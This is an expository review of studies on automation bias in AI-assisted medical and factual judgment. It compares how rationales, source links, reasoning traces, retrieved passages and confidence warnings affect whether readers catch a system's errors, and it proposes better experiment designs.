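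Ideally, readers would accept all of a system's correct answers and reject all of its wrong ones. A reader who always follows the system accepts every correct answer but rejects none of the wrong ones. If a justification only makes readers more likely to follow the system, they will accept more correct answers but reject fewer wrong ones. Their average accuracy can still improve, because most systems are right more often than wrong.

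### How often doctors follow wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

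Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference after adjustment was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

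Image-based explanations did little to shield clinicians from a biased model in a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, although many researchers had hoped that explanations would protect doctors. The clinicians used a model to help diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Jabbour's team had sometimes deliberately biased the model, and only some of the clinicians saw explanations of its predictions.

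An image explanation shows which parts of the image a model used, which gives a doctor little to dispute. A written justification contains statements that a reader can check, so it might work better.

### Rationales persuade whether or not the answer is right

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested rationales and links to sources separately. The study asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. Participants saw answers from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with or without a one-paragraph rationale and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, rationale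 and links.

| | Answer only | With rationale | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy, Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Reader's accuracy, Theta wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7), Theta right | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, Theta wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Reader's confidence (1 to 7), Theta right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
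| Reader's confidence, Theta wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes per question, Theta right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question, Theta wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Opened a link, Theta right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link, Theta wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

Rationales made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Participants rated the rationales for wrong answers 5.51 and those for right answers 5.52, so they evidently could not tell them apart. Links helped in both cases, though they raised agreement with right answers less than rationales did.

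The best form of justification depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and readers behaved as they did here, they would answer 62.7% of questions correctly with the answer only, 69.2% with links, 72.1% with a rationale and 74.2% with both. Links alone work better than a rationale alone only if the system is right less than about 75% of the time. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would therefore add rationales to a good system, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

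Written explanations also made people more accurate when a medical image classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right on 10 of every 12 images. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, and others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. When the classifier was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the written explanation and 8.6 points with the prediction and confidence alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and 14.6 points with the prediction and confidence alone.

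Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

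That seems likely, but the accuracy figures are weak support for it. Without help, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the classifier more than the physicians did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, gaining 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

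### Reasoning traces and radiologists

One trial seems to show that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

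Radiologists given GPT-4's reasoning traces were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the traces improved accuracy by helping the radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this, at least when traces are compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists given traces followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those given only the diagnosis followed 25.0% when the accompanying text was accurate and 30.6% when it was not. Those given the list of five followed far more, 63.3% and 80.0% respectively, perhaps because a list makes the options look complete.

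GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote a trace (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), so those radiologists had better advice to follow. Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The traces still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's output was correct. They had no significant advantage in a comparison limited to cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second check leaves out the cases where the formats differ most.

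The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the reasoning. When a diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning trace was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was faulty.

### Passages that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied extracts. They built a dermatology system that searches guidelines and textbooks and answers multiple-choice questions. In their experiment, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, in three steps:

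1. The physician answered without help.
2. The system displayed its answer with up to five passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The physician marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, but both depended heavily on the passages:

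| | At least one passage seemed to support the system's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when the passages didn't support it, but about two thirds of them gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think the dangerous passages are those about the right disease or drug that lack the fact needed to settle the question.

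The gap is large, but it may not be entirely due to the passages. The researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, and the physicians rated them after seeing the system's answer. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined both to read a passage as support and to switch. Some ambiguous questions may also have led to both a convincing passage and an unsure physician. No group saw the answer without a passage, so it is unknown how many physicians would have switched based on the answer alone. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from thinking about the question a second time.

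### Whether readers open the sources

Chanda and colleagues showed the passages on the screen and required participants to rate each one. When passages are only available through ordinary links, most people don't open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong.

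When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long per question (2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08). People who chose to open links may have been more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference.

These links were also better than many that language models supply. Kim and colleagues found that they were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers instructed models without a search tool to cite a PubMed record for every clinical claim. Only 15.3% of the 577 different records that Claude Opus 4.6 cited were clinically relevant. A doctor who checks only that such a record exists will find a real paper,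 but it may be about another disease.

To be exempt from the FDA's device rules, software must let readers review the basis of a recommendation, but many readers would probably not do so.

### Trust and time

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about language models often came from not being able to see how a model had arrived at its evidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in an image classifier and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

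Greater confidence is not a good sign that a reader has become more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' results, links raised confidence in a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.43 while also raising accuracy, and rationales raised confidence by a similar amount while lowering accuracy. Average accuracy can also rise while many individuals become less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with a classifier alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

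Xu and colleagues found that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without any help (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08), so the physicians had a better idea of when they might be wrong.

Rationales took readers almost no extra time in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Links added about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, probably because some people found a contradiction and had to resolve it. Chanda and colleagues planned 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, which is less than two minutes per question to answer, read the passages and decide again. That would fit into the three minutes clinicians usually spend on a search, but only because the system had already found the passages and highlighted the sentences.

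### A quoted passage against a fluent rationale

None of these experiments randomly assigned readers to either a quoted passage or a written rationale, so the two can only be compared indirectly. That comparison favours the passage if it contains the fact that determines the answer.

An accident in Kim and colleagues' materials helps explain why. Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When rationales contradicted themselves, 30.3% of participants answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when they were consistent. The population figures exposed the error, and a passage copied from a source is more likely to contain such figures than a paragraph that a model wrote to defend its answer.

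If a system answers "yes" to the statin question and wrongly cites Zheng and colleagues' trial, it could quote the trial's atrial fibrillation rates, which were almost the same with the statin as with placebo. Most doctors would notice that these rates don't support the answer, whereas a rationale about inflammation would hide the mismatch. But if the system cites Sakamoto and colleagues' study, the extract supports "yes", and doctors can't tell from it that a larger trial found otherwise. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did badly in a similar situation, when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

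Passages can also help readers when the system gives no answer. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist answered much more accurately with the passages a system had retrieved than without them. The radiologist had no system answer to follow blindly, but the result comes from only one person.

### Warnings, and answering first

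Another way to reduce automation bias is to tell the reader when to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged over three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

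A rating like this would be easy to add to a yes/no answer. It takes a second to read and, unlike a rationale, doesn't include arguments for the answer. However, it would falsely reassure readers whenever the three models made the same mistake, which is most likely for widely repeated claims.

It may also matter whether people see a prediction before or after making their own decision. Xu and colleagues tested both orders and found the same final accuracy. But among physicians with written explanations, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 points higher if they saw the prediction first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped more if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis. For literature questions, answering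 first is often impractical, since many doctors ask because they have no answer yet.

### An interface for checking claims

Developers were trying to make answers checkable before language models existed. *Usability survey of biomedical question answering systems* (Bauer and Berleant, 2012) compared three public systems. One, EAGLi, listed possible answers with confidence levels and grouped links to abstracts under the answer they supported. Bauer and Berleant thought that users would often still have to read the abstracts to check an answer, and that the many ratings and views could be confusing. They compared the systems themselves without testing users, and a 2024 review by Kell and colleagues found that this was still the usual practice a decade later.

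Liang and Sonntag (2025), in *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models*, built a more elaborate interface, and they did test it on a few users. It checks statements against the literature, for example the claim that 10–20% of people with severe mental disorders in poorer countries go untreated. It works as follows:

1. The user picks the claim, and a keyword search retrieves studies.
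2. For each study, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the user test) interprets the claim's key terms, picks out the relevant facts and compares each part of the claim with them. Here it would find that 76.3% to 85.4% of serious cases in less-developed countries went untreated.
3. Smaller models read this evaluation and label the study "support", "contradict" or "not enough information". The user can compare their labels.
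4. The interface colours the words of the evaluation that pushed a model towards or away from its label.
5. The user accepts the label or changes it, and a model writes a short justification for the final choice.

The colours come from SHAP values, which divide the credit for a model's output among the words it read. A word's value is the average change in the output when the word is added, over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose only two phrases matter, "76.3%" and "no treatment". The probability of "contradict" is 0.5 with neither, 0.7 with the first alone, 0.6 with the second alone and 0.9 with both. The value of "76.3%" is then

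> ½ × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.25

and the value of "no treatment" is 0.15. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

This tests what influenced the label, which a rationale alone does not do. But the colours apply to the evaluation rather than to the study itself, so if GPT-4o-mini misreads a percentage, the interface will highlight the wrong number as important. The last step is also odd for a checking tool, because the model writes a justification for whatever label the user chooses. A user who overrules a correct label therefore gets an argument for the mistake.

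Four medical students tried the system on 100 pairs of claim and study (20 claims with five studies each). Their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) was 0.74 without the evaluations and colours and 0.81 with them. All four rated the transparency of the reasoning 4 out of 5. One said the model sometimes overlooked small details in a claim. Liang and Sonntag then added a way for users to point out an error and have the model try again.

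Liang and Sonntag suggest that agreement rose because the explanations built trust and the students changed fewer of the model's labels. Automation bias would also raise agreement, since four people who all accept one model's labels agree perfectly even when the labels are wrong. Liang and Sonntag could not check whether the students became more accurate, because they took the claims from the part of SciFact whose correct labels are not public. They could have checked this with claims from the development part, which has public labels and which they used to score the models.

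### From diagnosis to yes/no questions

Most of this evidence comes from diagnosis, where a doctor can check the advice against the patient's symptoms or scan. A doctor who asks whether statins prevent atrial fibrillation has less to check the answer against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Kim and colleagues used yes/no questions, but the questions were general knowledge and the readers were not clinicians. Chanda and colleagues used medical questions, but these came from exams and had several answer options.

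*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620 real questions from physicians and randomly assigned 149 physicians to see the answers with or without citations. The physicians rated the answers but did not have to make decisions with them. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the four products they rated, also ran the surveys.

Studies that plant errors may also exaggerate the danger, because the errors are more frequent than a good system's and a doctor in a study has less at stake than one treating a patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A program could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot.

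Chanda and colleagues propose a more informative experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, evidence that is merely on the same topic, evidence that contradicts the answer, or no evidence. Yes/no questions would suit this design well because each has only one wrong answer. Adding a group that sees written rationales would allow researchers to compare the effects of rationales and evidence.

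A study comparing two forms of justification would have to be large. Suppose doctors who start with a correct answer keep it after wrong advice 35% of the time with one form and 60% with the other. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 59 such decisions per group. Only 48 of Chanda and colleagues' 736 decisions involved a correct initial answer followed by wrong advice. At that rate, two groups would need about 1,800 decisions in total, unless the researchers planted more errors than a real system makes.
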